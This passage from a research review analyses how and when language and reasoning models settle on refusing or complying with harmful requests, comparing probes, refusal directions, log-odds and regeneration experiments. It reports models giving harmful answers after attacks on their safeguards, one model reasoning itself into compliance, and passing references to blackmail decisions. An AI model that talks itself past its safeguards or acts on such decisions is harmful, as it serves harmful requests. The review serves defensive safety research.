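| R1-7B | 20% | 0.8 |

The effect is very large in R1-8B and small in R1-7B. But R1-8B's projection also dropped noticeably at the first token on *harmless* requests, while R1-7B's stayed fairly stable, so R1-8B's drop is less specific to harmful requests.

One likely reason is the opening word. Yang and colleagues found that the vast majority of responses began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. They had chosen their attention heads by how much these affected whether the chat model's first word was "Sure" or "I". The resulting vector probably tracks friendly openings as well as refusal, so the signal along it would drop whenever a model begins with "Okay", whatever follows. If other reasoning models also start nearly every chain of thought this way, that would explain why Ri and colleagues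 learned so little from the first word.

The start of the reasoning affects the outcome. When Yang and colleagues forced the chain of thought to begin with the word "Safety", harmful answers fell from 37% to 4% in R1-8B and from 49% to 20% in R1-7B. Adding the refusal vectors at only the first token had a similar effect, reducing the rates to 7% and 15%.

This doesn't show that the natural drop causes the failures. The word "Safety" remains in the text, and the model continues from it, which could change the reasoning even if the projection played no role. R1-7B also gave more harmful answers than R1-8B before the intervention, although its drop was far smaller. If bigger drops led to more failures, one would expect R1-8B to have given more, but two models are too few to settle this.

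A low projection at the first token may not determine whether the model refuses, either. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in R1-8B depends on both the activations and the reasoning text the model has already written.

### Harm recognized during the answer

Chua and colleagues tracked the harm and refusal readings while chat models without a chain of thought wrote their answers. After a successful attack on the model's safeguards, the harm reading often returned as the model wrote the harmful answer. For some kinds of attack, the refusal reading also returned, but the model still complied. They conclude that the refusal signal came too late to change the answer.

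That is possible, but their measurements are weak evidence of how late it came. Their response directions are averages over 32 tokens, and if harmful content begins at token 20, for example, only 13 of those tokens contain it. They then measured each group of responses at the token where its signal peaked, because the peak's position varied between attacks. Using the peak gives a higher reading than a token chosen in advance would, and it means the groups aren't compared at the same token.

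The refusal reading may also partly reflect harmful content, depending on the model. At layer 27, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions for responses was 0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B but 0.69 in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Qwen, recognizing harmful content would therefore raise the refusal reading even if the model were no more likely to refuse.

Based on these results, Chua and colleagues trained the models so that harmful content activates both directions together, at the end of the prompt and during the answer. Across four kinds of attack, the average share of harmful answers fell from 43% to 9% in Llama and from 63% to 13% in Qwen. Training at only one of the two places reduced harmful answers about as much. Training can therefore connect recognition during the answer to refusal, but most of the improvement didn't require this connection.

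### Do the curves contradict each other?

| Study | What it plots | Layer | Positions | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Refusal score from one probe | Last | Prompt, reasoning and closing tokens | Plateau, then a drop at the closing tokens |
| Ri and colleagues | Distance between refusing and complying runs | Last | Reasoning without closing tokens | U |
| Yang and colleagues | Projection on a chat model's refusal vectors | Average of all | End of prompt and start of reasoning | Drop at the first generated token |
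| Chua and colleagues | Projections on harm and refusal directions | One late layer | End of prompt and peak token of the answer | Harm reading returns during the answer |

The three studies of reasoning models all tested R1-8B, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation.

More importantly, the curves with sudden drops show the level of a signal, while the U-shaped curve shows the separation between two groups. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose half the runs refuse. In the middle of the reasoning, refusing runs score 0.9 and complying runs score 0.8. At the closing tokens, they score 0.9 and 0.1. The average falls from 0.85 to 0.50, while the separation grows from 0.1 to 0.8.

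The same distinction applies at the first token. If the opening "Okay" lowers every run's projection by the same amount, the average drops but the distance between refusing and complying runs does not change. Yang and colleagues can then see the average collapse at the same token where Ri and colleagues find the outcome easy to predict.

The curves cover few of the same tokens at the end of the reasoning. Ri and colleagues remove the markers around the chain of thought before choosing their 100 positions, so their last position is the token just before the closing marker, and the cliff comes at the closing tokens. Their U-shaped curve could therefore rise at its right-hand end even if a cliff follows immediately after it.

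The reasoning doesn't start at the same position in every run either, because *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* includes the prompt in its scale from 0 to 100. Some of the gradual rise before the plateau could therefore be a sudden change at the start of the reasoning that looks gradual because normalized position doesn't align the runs.

One real disagreement remains over what the plateau means. Yin and colleagues interpret it as an intention to refuse that the model abandons at the last moment. Ri and colleagues argue that the outcome is mostly settled early, partly because separate answers sampled from the first fifth of the reasoning usually agreed. If a run was already heading for compliance at that point, a high score on the plateau can't mean the model was going to refuse.

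These findings are easiest to reconcile if the plateau mostly reflects recognition of harm. The probe's training examples would allow this, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found a comparable switch from harm to outcome within the prompt. The probe is also applied far from its training position. Activations mid-sentence differ in many ways from those at a closing token, and any difference along w shifts the score. Yin and colleagues compare the plateau with the score on normal prompts, which rules out a shift that affects all requests equally but not one specific to harmful requests.

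None of these studies tests this explanation directly, and one result counts against a simple version of it. In models with a cliff, cutting the reasoning short made refusal more common, which shouldn't have happened if the outcome had been fixed at the start. Perhaps some runs in these models change course late, while others were never going to refuse.

### Averaging at the closing tokens

Averaging across runs is safest at the closing tokens, because they are the same in every run and a researcher can match them exactly without normalizing position. As in the template region, any difference between two runs at a given token must come from the preceding text. The probe in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* was trained on the last of these tokens, so its scores are easiest to interpret there.

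Measuring at a token that is the same in every run also reduces noise. Suppose that in the middle of the reasoning, differences in wording add 9 to the variance of the refusal score and everything else adds 1. At a closing token, the variance is only 1. A researcher would then need ten times as many runs to estimate the average score in the middle as precisely as at the closing token.

It still seems worthwhile to average each closing token separately across runs, rather than average several tokens within a run, because the cliff happens within those tokens. Refusing and complying runs also need separate averages. R1-8B gave harmful answers to 32% of the requests in one benchmark, so an average over all its runs mixes the two outcomes. If that average fell from 0.9 to 0.6, a third of the runs could have dropped to 0 while the rest stayed at 0.9, or every run could have dropped to 0.6. The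 drop would be a plausible sign of a decision to comply only in the first case.

### Which single-run plots would help

One could tell these cases apart by plotting each R1-8B run's refusal score over its last 50 reasoning tokens and all its closing tokens, colored by whether the run refuses or complies. If the score falls only in complying runs, the cliff tracks the outcome, but if it falls just as far in refusing runs, the cliff is mostly an effect of position. Counting the tokens over which each run's score falls would also show whether the cliff is as steep in single runs as in the average.

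A second plot would need a new probe, trained only on harmful requests, with examples of both refusal and compliance taken from throughout the reasoning. This would make harm less of a confounder and avoid applying the probe far from the positions it was trained on. If runs that ended in compliance scored low from the start, the plateau in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* would be recognition of harm. If they scored high and then fell at the closing tokens, the model would have switched from refusing to complying late, as Yin and colleagues propose.

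The best way to examine the drop at the first token would be to compare many runs of one prompt that all begin with "Okay", some of which eventually refuse. Since these runs don't diverge until after that word, the drop must be the same in all of them and can't explain why their outcomes differ. It would be interesting to see where the projections of refusing and complying runs begin to separate.

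*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) plots scores for compliance and perceived harm at the end of each sentence in a single run of the reasoning model s1.1-7B. Compliance rises and perceived harm falls during the reasoning, after the model writes sentences that justify answering, rather than at the closing tokens. Scoring at sentence ends is sensible because the tokens there are mostly punctuation, which varies less than words do. One illustrative run can't show how common this pattern is, but plotting a few hundred unselected runs could.

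## Timing decisions from output probabilities

Most of the curves compared so far depend on a probe or direction fitted to examples, so their shape can reflect the fit as well as the model. Output probabilities need no fitting. At any token, a researcher can calculate how likely the model is to continue with one answer rather than another, and track that number until the answer appears. The most careful work of this kind uses arithmetic questions, and the method is hard to apply to refusal because a model can refuse in so many ways.

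### The log-odds between two answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, study questions that have only two possible answers, yes and no. After each token t of a run, they compute the log-odds

δ(t) = log P(yes | text so far) − log P(no | text so far)

Here P(yes) is the total probability of a short list of ways to write the answer, such as the line "Verdict: yes". The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The software only scores these continuations, so the scoring doesn't change the run.

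The sigmoid of δ is the probability of yes divided by the total probability of yes and no. If δ is 0, the two answers are equally likely, and if δ is 2, this value is 0.88.

The log-odds δ measure only how likely the two answers are relative to each other. Halfway through a sum, the model might give "Verdict: yes" a probability of one in a billion and "Verdict: no" one in ten billion. Then δ is 2.3, although the model is very unlikely to write either answer next. δ is best interpreted as showing which answer the model would favor if it had to give one immediately.

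### Onset, commitment and lead

Zhang and colleagues define three quantities for each run:

onset = the first token at which a simple text-matching program can read the answer

commitment time = the earliest t before onset such that δ(t) favors the final answer, |δ(t)| ≥ γ, and δ favors that answer at every later token up to onset

lead = onset − commitment time

They set the threshold γ to 2. As an invented example, suppose a run gives the answer "yes" at token 10, with these log-odds before it:

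| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 2.5 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −2.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

At token 1, δ passes the threshold and favors yes, but it turns negative at token 3, so token 1 is not the commitment time. From token 5 on, δ stays positive but doesn't reach 2 until token 7, so the commitment time is 7 and the lead is 3 tokens. The dip to 1.6 at token 8 doesn't matter, because only the sign has to hold after commitment. If the value at token 8 were −0.1 instead, the commitment time would move to 9 and the lead would shrink to 1. Like Dalton's k*, this measure depends heavily on the last token that favors the other answer.

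### Results on arithmetic

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 352 arithmetic questions. In the basic condition, the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even. It filled in a five-line template with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a yes-or-no verdict. The second condition reworded the template, and the third replaced "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative". The fourth asked whether one sum was larger than another.

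| Condition | Mean onset | Mean lead | Median lead | Mean lead, stricter rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 43.1 | 17.4 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Different wording | 53.8 | 19.7 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Different answer words | 41.3 | 17.2 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Which sum is larger | 36.6 | 31.1 | 36 if correct, 14 if wrong | 13.7 |

The template explains much of the mean leads of 17 to 31 tokens. Once the model has written "even", only a line break and the label "Verdict:" come before "yes". A lead of 3 or 4 tokens could therefore mean only that the verdict follows from the previous line. By a rough count, a lead of 9 or 10 tokens reaches back to the end of the total, whose last digit gives the answer. So in a typical even-or-odd run, the log-odds seem to settle at about the point where the model finishes the calculation.

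In the comparison task, δ settled almost at the first token in at least half of the runs with a correct answer, before the model had written any sums, presumably because the size of the numbers in the question suggested the answer. Ten of the 64 runs ended in a wrong answer, and in eight of those δ settled on that answer an average of 19 tokens before the model stated it. The log-odds therefore track the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

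Raising the threshold from 2 to 8 shortened the mean leads, but they were still 14 to 21 tokens, so the results don't depend much on the threshold. The stricter rerun shows that the results depend more on the template.

### Why the definition works only in hindsight

Zhang and colleagues made the model always choose the most likely token, so restarting a run partway through would reproduce the same answer. That test would show the model committing to its answer at the start of every run, however difficult the question. The log-odds avoid this problem because they also measure the probability of the answer the model doesn't give.

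This also means that δ doesn't measure whether the outcome can still change. In the invented run, δ favors "no" at token 4, but if the model always takes the likeliest token, the run is already bound to end in "yes".

The commitment time depends on the final answer and on every value of δ before it, so nobody can calculate it while the model is still writing. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that used only past values, stopping as soon as |δ| reached 2 and the last three available signs agreed. It predicted the final answer in 95% of comparison runs but in only 51% to 52% of the even-or-odd runs, which is about chance. In the basic condition, the answer came at token 43.1 on average, and the rule stopped 42.9 tokens before it. The log-odds were thus already beyond the threshold at the start, in a direction unrelated to the answer.

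A better rule could be set to wait until the run was 35% to 75% complete. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings on some runs and tested them on others, where the rule was right in 90% to 100% of cases. It works partly because it uses the model's progress through a template of known length, which wouldn't be available for free-form reasoning.

The false confidence at the start can also inflate the lead. If δ favors yes from the first token without good reason, and the calculation later happens to give yes, the definition counts the run as committed from the start. Suppose this happens in 22% of runs, giving a lead of 43 tokens, and the other 78% commit 10 tokens before the answer. The mean lead is then 17 tokens and the median 10, as in the basic condition. The actual distribution may differ, but the gap between mean and median is a reason to prefer the median here.

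### Why steering did not change the answers

In a small follow-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues pushed activations along a direction that predicted δ. At the strongest setting, δ moved the intended way in 68% of cases, but only by 0.115 on average. δ was about 2.6 from zero on average, so the push moved it less than a twentieth of the way to the other answer. The favored answer changed in 1.6% of cases, and none of the readable final answers changed.

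The experiment doesn't show that the model uses this signal to choose its answer, but the push was too small to rule this out.

The direction may also be specific to the prompt format. A linear readout of δ from one layer had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true value when the training and test prompts had the same format. The correlation fell to 0.44 when the readout was trained on the other formats and tested on the reworded template. Computing the log-odds directly avoids this problem, although the result depends on the chosen answer phrases.

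### What a refusal version would need

To calculate the same log-odds for refusal, a researcher would need a list of ways to refuse and a list of ways to comply, and no short list covers either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified the replies of 16 models to 200 harmful requests in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. About 90% of the refusals were explicit, and users had to infer the rest. Apologies appeared in over 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in at most 4% of refusals by those from early 2026. "Sorry" is therefore a good marker of refusal for some older models but nearly useless for these newer ones.

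A single phrase can also be a poor measure of refusal within one model. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't" as a refusal score for Llama-3.2-3B. The paper reports that the phrase covers about 88% of refusals, but the score's AUROC is only 0.764.

The opening word seems to be a much better sign of refusal in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. In Llama-3.1-8B, 99.5% of refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of other answers. In Qwen3-8B, 94.4% of refusals began with "I" or "As", compared with 0.8% of other answers. But Qwen3-8B refused only 375 times in over 29,000 answers, so that 0.8% amounts to about 230 answers that were not refusals. As a result, only about 60% of the Qwen answers that began with "I" or "As"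 were refusals, compared with 87% of the Llama answers that began with "I".

Compiling a list of ways to comply is even harder, because a helpful answer can begin with almost anything. Llama's other answers most often began with "The" or "To", which have no particular connection with agreeing to help.

Changes in wording can also look like changes in the decision. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* sampled Qwen2.5-7B's answers, with increasing randomness, to harmful prompts that the model refuses when it always picks the most likely token. The share of answers that opened with a standard refusal phrase fell from 73% to 47%. The share that coherently did something other than refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%, because most of the remaining answers were refusals in different words. Log-odds based on the standard phrases would make refusal look much weaker than it was.

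The onset of a refusal also needs a definition, but this matters less in chat models. Seven models in the same paper refused 8,512 times, and only 31 of those refusals came after the model had begun as if it were complying, typically about 22 tokens in. A judge that reads the answer as it grows could find the onset in both cases.

### Refusal words during reasoning

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, come close to a refusal version of the log-odds. They compare the probabilities of refusal words and compliance words as the next token:

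R = log(total probability of refusal words) − log(total probability of compliance words)

They then measured how much each attention and MLP step changes R, added up the changes over all layers, and took the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. In six Qwen reasoning models, the difference for the MLP steps was small at 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.8 at the token before the first word of the answer. With reasoning switched off, it was 13.9 at the same position. But probes could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts at every position tested.

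Weng and colleagues conclude that the models keep recognizing harm during the reasoning but delay the refusal until the answer starts. Their measure, R, can't distinguish this from an early decision that it detects only then. Midway through a sentence of reasoning, the next word is unlikely to be "sorry" or "sure", whether or not the model will refuse. R would therefore probably jump at the start of the answer even if the model had decided a thousand tokens earlier.

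A fairer test would compare the refusal and compliance openings at places where either could come next. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) creates such places by making the model answer immediately after each reasoning step, much as Dalton did with arithmetic. A researcher could calculate R where that answer begins. The interruption may affect the result, though, since *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found more refusals when the reasoning was cut short.

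On mathematics problems, confidence in the final answer tends to jump within single runs. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured it after every reasoning step in 3,119 runs. The largest rise in a run was typically 4.6 times the second largest, whereas the two would be about equal if confidence rose steadily. Because this ratio is calculated separately for each run, differences in when the jump occurs don't blur it. The jump often came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in one Gemma model, but after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. The same ratio would be just as easy to calculate for refusal.

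### Word predictions inside the layers

Researchers can also follow a word prediction through the layers at a single token. The usual tool is the logit lens, which takes the activation h after a middle layer and applies the step that normally comes after the last one:

word scores at layer ℓ = W · norm(h_ℓ)

W is the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each word, and norm is the model's final rescaling. The result shows which word the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

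Early layers may not store information in a form that this step can use. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) points out that the top predictions from early layers are hard to trust. Most of these predictions are words outside the thousand most frequent, probably just because most of the vocabulary is. A refinement called the tuned lens replaces h with Ah + b, where A and b are learned separately for each layer to make the prediction match the model's final one as closely as possible. This training doesn't require examples labeled as refusals.

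*Refusal-Gated Decoding* applied the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. Every refusal began "I'm sorry, but I". "Sorry" was the top prediction in none of the refusals at layer 18, in 14 by layer 22, and in all 17 by layer 23. According to the paper, this shows when certain words become the leading prediction but does not identify a causal decision point.

"Sorry" is the third token of the answer, so the model had written "I'm" before these layers began to predict it. A linear readout at the last token of the prompt could already predict refusal with an AUROC above 0.99 in all seven models tested. Layer 23 is therefore late in the calculation of one token, but that doesn't show how late in the run the model decides to refuse.

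Epifantsev and colleagues used the tuned lens to compare two versions of the same questions, at the last token of the prompt. One version offered four lettered options, and the other was open-ended. Both models almost never refused the version with options, even for questions that they often refused in the open-ended version. The predictions also developed differently:

| | Correct letter rises | Refusal word rises |
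|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layers 15–18 | Layers 11–25 |
| Qwen3-8B | Layers 22–25 | Layers 16–35 |

They describe this as a fast route to a letter and a slower build-up toward refusal. But the curves are averages over many questions, so sudden jumps at different layers for different questions could also produce the gradual rise. The evidence for the fast route to a letter is stronger, because an average can hardly rise within three layers unless most of the individual curves do. Plotting the refusal word's curve separately for each question would show whether it rises gradually.

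Even if a refusal score rises gradually across layers, the whole rise happens within one token, so it would appear as a single point in a plot over tokens. The score can also rise slowly over 500 tokens of reasoning even if the calculation at each token changes abruptly from one layer to the next.

### When position and time come apart

An ordinary language model writes the tokens of its answer in order. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made up entirely of blanks and fills it in over many passes. On each pass, the model predicts a token for every blank, and the software keeps some of these predictions and leaves the other positions blank. A token near the end can therefore be settled before one near the beginning.

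The order in which a model settles on words can differ greatly from their order in the text. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) reports that, on mathematics problems, the predicted words of the final answer tended to settle well before the last pass, while the model kept changing most of the words in the reasoning.

In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined refusal in two such models, LLaDA and Dream. "Sorry" and "can't" were the top prediction most often in the first 8% of passes and near the start of the answer. Refusals therefore usually come early in both time and position, but researchers can vary the two separately in these models.

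Wang and colleagues tested the effect of position alone by inserting a refusal sentence at different places in the blank answer before the first pass. When no refusal was inserted, the version of LLaDA without chat training gave unsafe answers to 86% of harmful requests. This fell to 8% with the sentence at the start of the answer, 35% with it halfway through, and 42% with it three quarters of the way through. Even at the latest position, the sentence had a large effect, which couldn't happen in an ordinary model because the earlier words would already be written.

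To vary the timing, the researchers fixed a refusal word during a chosen pass, provided that it was already the top prediction at some open position. Doing this in the earliest passes made the models without chat training safer, but it had little effect after about the eighth pass. Some of the decline may have occurred simply because the researchers changed nothing when no open position had a refusal word as its top prediction, which may have happened more often in later passes.

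Wang and colleagues also took measurements without intervening. They counted a refusal signal if a refusal word was the top prediction at any of the first 16 positions in any pass. They then measured the longest series of consecutive passes in which refusal words kept more than a small amount of probability at a position that was still open.

| Model and answer | Refusal signal appeared | Average persistence, in passes |
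|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 7.4 |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 21.3 |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 4.9 |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 18.8 |

Almost every answer, including the unsafe ones, contained a refusal signal at some point, so the signal's presence is weak evidence of the outcome. Its duration is much stronger evidence. In an ordinary model, too, a brief spike in a refusal score may be compatible with either outcome.

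The persistence figures should be interpreted carefully because the count at each position stops when the software fixes a word there. If a model settles early on a word such as "Sure", the count ends early, so short persistence could be a result of complying rather than a cause. However, when Wang and colleagues compared only the positions that were still open, refusal words still had less probability in unsafe answers through the early and middle passes, so the cutoff doesn't fully explain the difference.

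They then tested a rule that fixed a refusal word in place once it had stayed strong for three passes in a row. On one set of harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 29% to 23% in LLaDA and from 10% to 5% in Dream, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks. LLaDA's modest gain suggests that many of its refusal signals fade before three passes or are too weak to meet the rule's other conditions.

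## Regenerating from partial reasoning

Output probabilities show which answer a model favors at a given token, but not whether the run could still end the other way. Regenerating the rest of the run from that token many times tests this more directly. Two groups have done this for refusals in reasoning models, and their results for GPT-OSS-20B look contradictory. The outcome seems to settle gradually in one experiment and within the first fifth of the reasoning in the other. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the disagreement, because easy prompts dominate an average over all prompts.

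### How regeneration works

The researcher takes a finished run, keeps the prompt and the chain of thought up to some point, and deletes the rest. The model continues from there, picking tokens at random as usual, until it has written a new ending to its reasoning and a new answer. The researcher repeats this m times, counts the refusals r, and computes

estimated chance of refusal at the cut = r / m

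Regenerating from successive points in a run gives a curve that estimates p(t), the chance of refusal given all the text up to token t. This requires a way to classify finished answers, but no probe or list of refusal phrases.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) regenerated from every token of GPT-3.5's answers, which took about a million tokens per answer. Cutting only between sentences takes less compute. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) introduced this sentence-level form in *Thought Anchors* and used it on mathematics problems, generating 100 continuations from each cut. The chains of thought averaged 144 sentences, so covering a chain of average length takes 14,400 continuations.

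To measure what a single sentence S does, they go back to just before S and let the model write something else. They keep only the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from S, since the model often writes nearly the same sentence again. For refusal, the comparison could be a simple difference:

effect of S = chance of refusal after S − chance of refusal after a different sentence

The model can also restate a deleted idea later in its reasoning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore regenerates the reasoning repeatedly until the deleted sentence's content does not reappear. Without this step, deleting a sentence that recognizes harm in a refusal experiment might appear to have no effect because the model writes the same thing two sentences later.

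Making the model answer immediately partway through its reasoning measures something different from letting it regenerate the rest. If the model always writes a decisive sentence near the end of its reasoning, immediate answers taken before that sentence make the outcome look open, even though every full continuation would end the same way. Bogdan and colleagues tried both methods. Calculations had the largest effect on immediate answers, while planning and backtracking had the largest effect when the model regenerated the remaining reasoning.

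An immediate answer can be the opposite of the one the model gives after its full reasoning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a case in which a model had to prioritize either a dog or a camera. With its full reasoning, it chose the dog. When the software ended the same reasoning after 64, 128 or 256 tokens, the model chose the camera each time.

### How many continuations are enough?

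With few continuations, the refusal rate at a cut is very uncertain. The table gives 95% limits.

| Continuations | Plausible refusal rates if half refuse | Compliance rate still plausible if all refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22% to 78% | Up to 31% |
| 10 | 24% to 76% | Up to 26% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | Up to 3% |

If a model would still comply one time in ten, ten continuations from the same cut will all refuse about 35% of the time. A commitment point based on ten continuations can therefore come too early. Requiring the same result at every later cut makes this less likely because it uses more continuations.

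Random variation also produces jumps. If the true chance of refusal stays at 50% from one sentence to the next, two sets of ten continuations still differ by four or more refusals about one time in nine. A 50-sentence chain would therefore show five or six apparent jumps with no change in the model's behavior.

Researchers need closer to 100 continuations per cut to see the position and size of a change in a single run.

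### Five chains for every prompt

Before looking for the point where refusal is settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses. They collected 1,946 different prompts from five sets of harmful and borderline requests. For this test they added 500 borderline prompts, because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused most of the original prompts. The other three models, R1-8B, R1-7B and Qwen3-8B, were trained to imitate the output of larger models.

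Each model wrote five chains of thought for every prompt, and then five answers after each chain, for up to 25 answers per prompt. A judge model scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and specific compliance. Yamaguchi and colleagues then compared two standard deviations:

- the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a prompt
- the standard deviation of the five scores that follow one chain, averaged over the prompt's chains

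If the chain made no difference, the five scores after any one chain should vary about as much as all 25 scores. If some chains always led to refusal and others always to compliance, the 25 scores would vary a lot, but the five scores after any one chain would not vary.

| Average over prompts | R1-8B | R1-7B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance score | 0.621 | 0.645 | 0.484 | 0.228 |
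| Standard deviation, all answers to a prompt | 0.212 | 0.230 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| Standard deviation, answers after one chain | 0.108 | 0.118 | 0.065 | 0.003 |

The comparison works like a randomized experiment because the prompt is the same each time and the chains differ only through random token sampling. Any reliable difference in the answers must therefore come from the text of the chains.

However, the size of the drop is partly misleading, because a standard deviation calculated from five scores tends to be smaller than one calculated from 25. Suppose a model complies 5% of the time whatever its reasoning. Most groups of five answers would contain no compliance, so their standard deviation would be 0. The standard deviation would average about 0.09 for groups of five and 0.18 for all 25 answers, even though the chain has no effect on compliance.

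Some of the roughly twofold drop in R1-8B and R1-7B could therefore come from sample size. Shuffling each prompt's 25 answers into random groups of five would show how much. The fifteenfold drop in GPT-OSS-20B is far too large for sample size to explain. Individual prompts also provide clear evidence. For one prompt, five chains by R1-8B had mean compliance scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and all ten answers from each chain had the same score.

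### Settling on divided prompts

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the sentences that settled the outcome. They used only prompts whose scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall and at most 0.03 within chains. With five complete chains per prompt and scores near 0 or 1, these thresholds select prompts for which two chains led to one outcome and three to the other.

They drew 32 such prompts for R1-8B and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B. They cut each chain after every sentence, generated ten new endings from each cut, and plotted the standard deviation of the compliance scores against the normalized position of the cut, averaged over the prompts. They had chosen prompts whose outcomes varied between chains but were nearly fixed once a chain was complete, so the curve had to start high and end near zero, and only its shape in between is informative.

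In R1-8B, the average dropped sharply early in the reasoning, often after one sentence, and stayed low. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell more gradually throughout the reasoning.

To examine the early drop, the researchers started R1-8B's reasoning with one of its own opening sentences and generated 15 continuations. For one prompt, two similar openings led to mean compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same openings had a similar effect in R1-7B, with scores of 1.00 and 0.13, perhaps because both models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

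These were some of the clearest cases. Across the six prompts with reported results, 16 of 28 openings gave R1-8B a mean score of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, and the other 12 left the outcome more open. So the first sentence can settle the outcome in R1-8B, but it often doesn't, even on prompts selected because the reasoning matters.

This fits the earlier finding that R1-8B gave far fewer harmful answers when its reasoning began with the word "Safety". Yang and colleagues also tried safety-related openings of up to eight tokens, but longer openings did not consistently work better.

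Yang and colleagues chose the openings themselves, though, so their result shows what can change the outcome but not what normally changes it. In Macar and colleagues' tests of decisions about blackmail, handwritten sentences inserted into the reasoning had small and unstable effects, while sentences that the model had generated at that point could have much larger ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested openings that R1-8B itself had generated, which are better evidence about its ordinary runs.

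### Answers after a fifth of the reasoning

Ri and colleagues pooled harmful and benign prompts, without restricting the test to divided ones. They sampled eight chains of reasoning for each prompt, cut every chain at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. Their continuation variance is the mean of the 4q(1 − q) values described earlier, where q is the share of refusals. If each answer were a coin toss, its expected value would be 0.875. In all four models, it was below 0.2 after 20% of the reasoning and fell further at later cuts.

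A mean of 0.2 could arise because every cut still leads to the less common outcome about 6% of the time, or because 77% of the cuts are completely settled and the other 23% are equally likely to go either way (0.23 × 0.875 ≈ 0.2). Only the second case includes many runs whose outcome is still far from settled.

It also isn't clear whether the model could still reason after the cut. Ri and colleagues describe sampling final responses from each piece, and in a related test they forced the model to answer once it had used a set fraction of its reasoning. If they did the same here, a low variance means that the model would answer consistently if it stopped reasoning at that point, though more reasoning could still change the answer. In the related test, most of the models complied more often when they could use more of their reasoning, so some answers must have changed after the earlier cuts.

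They also compared runs with reasoning on and off, running each prompt 32 times in each mode and labeling it by the more common outcome. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, 70% to 97% of prompts got the same label in both modes. Reasoning moved three of the models toward compliance and GPT-OSS-20B toward refusal.

This fits the idea that the prompt largely determines the outcome, but the label is coarse. If the model refuses a prompt in 17 of 32 runs without reasoning and in all 32 with reasoning, the prompt's label stays the same. More lenient measures mostly supported the broader conclusion that reasoning did not make models better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

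### Apparent changes of mind

Chains of thought often shift from leaning toward refusal to leaning toward compliance, or the reverse. Ri and colleagues tested whether these shifts affect the answer. They generated four chains for each of 500 prompts, half of them harmful and half benign. Three AI models labeled every sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance or neutral. In a sample of chains, all three gave the same label to 64% of sentences.

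For each shift, Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning at the last sentence with the old leaning and at the last sentence with the new one, then sampled 100 final answers from each cut. They called the outcome locked if at most 5% or at least 95% of the answers sampled from the cut before the shift were refusals.

Only 15% to 34% of chains contained a shift. About 74% of the shifts came when the outcome was already locked, with little difference between models. Between 71% and 92% of the shifts produced no statistically significant change in the refusal rate. The significant changes were nearly always in the direction the text suggested.

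GPT-OSS-20B had the fewest shifts, at 0.32 per chain, but 28% of them had a significant effect, compared with 8% in Qwen3-8B. This is at least consistent with GPT-OSS-20B settling more slowly on divided prompts.

The test can miss small effects. When the refusal rate is near 50%, two samples of 100 answers each have to differ by about 14 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Several five-point shifts could together change the outcome of many runs without any single shift reaching significance.

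### Why GPT-OSS-20B seems to settle both early and late

The gradual change on divided prompts is compatible with the low variance after 20% of the reasoning. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' data, GPT-OSS-20B prompts had an average standard deviation of 0.045. Since a divided prompt needed a standard deviation of at least 0.43, at most about 10% of the prompts could have been divided.

Suppose that 90% of prompts always produce the same outcome, and that on the other 10% the odds stay even until the last sentence of the model's reasoning. The continuation variance would be 0.1 × 0.875, or about 0.09, at every cut before that sentence. A pooled average would make the model look as if it had settled early, even though the outcome of every uncertain prompt was decided in the last sentence.

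This seems like the most likely explanation, though the experiments also differ in other ways:

| | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Ri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 32 with divided outcomes | All harmful and benign prompts |
| After the cut | Model regenerates the reasoning and the answer | Model gives a final answer, possibly at once |
| Answers per cut | 10 | 8 |
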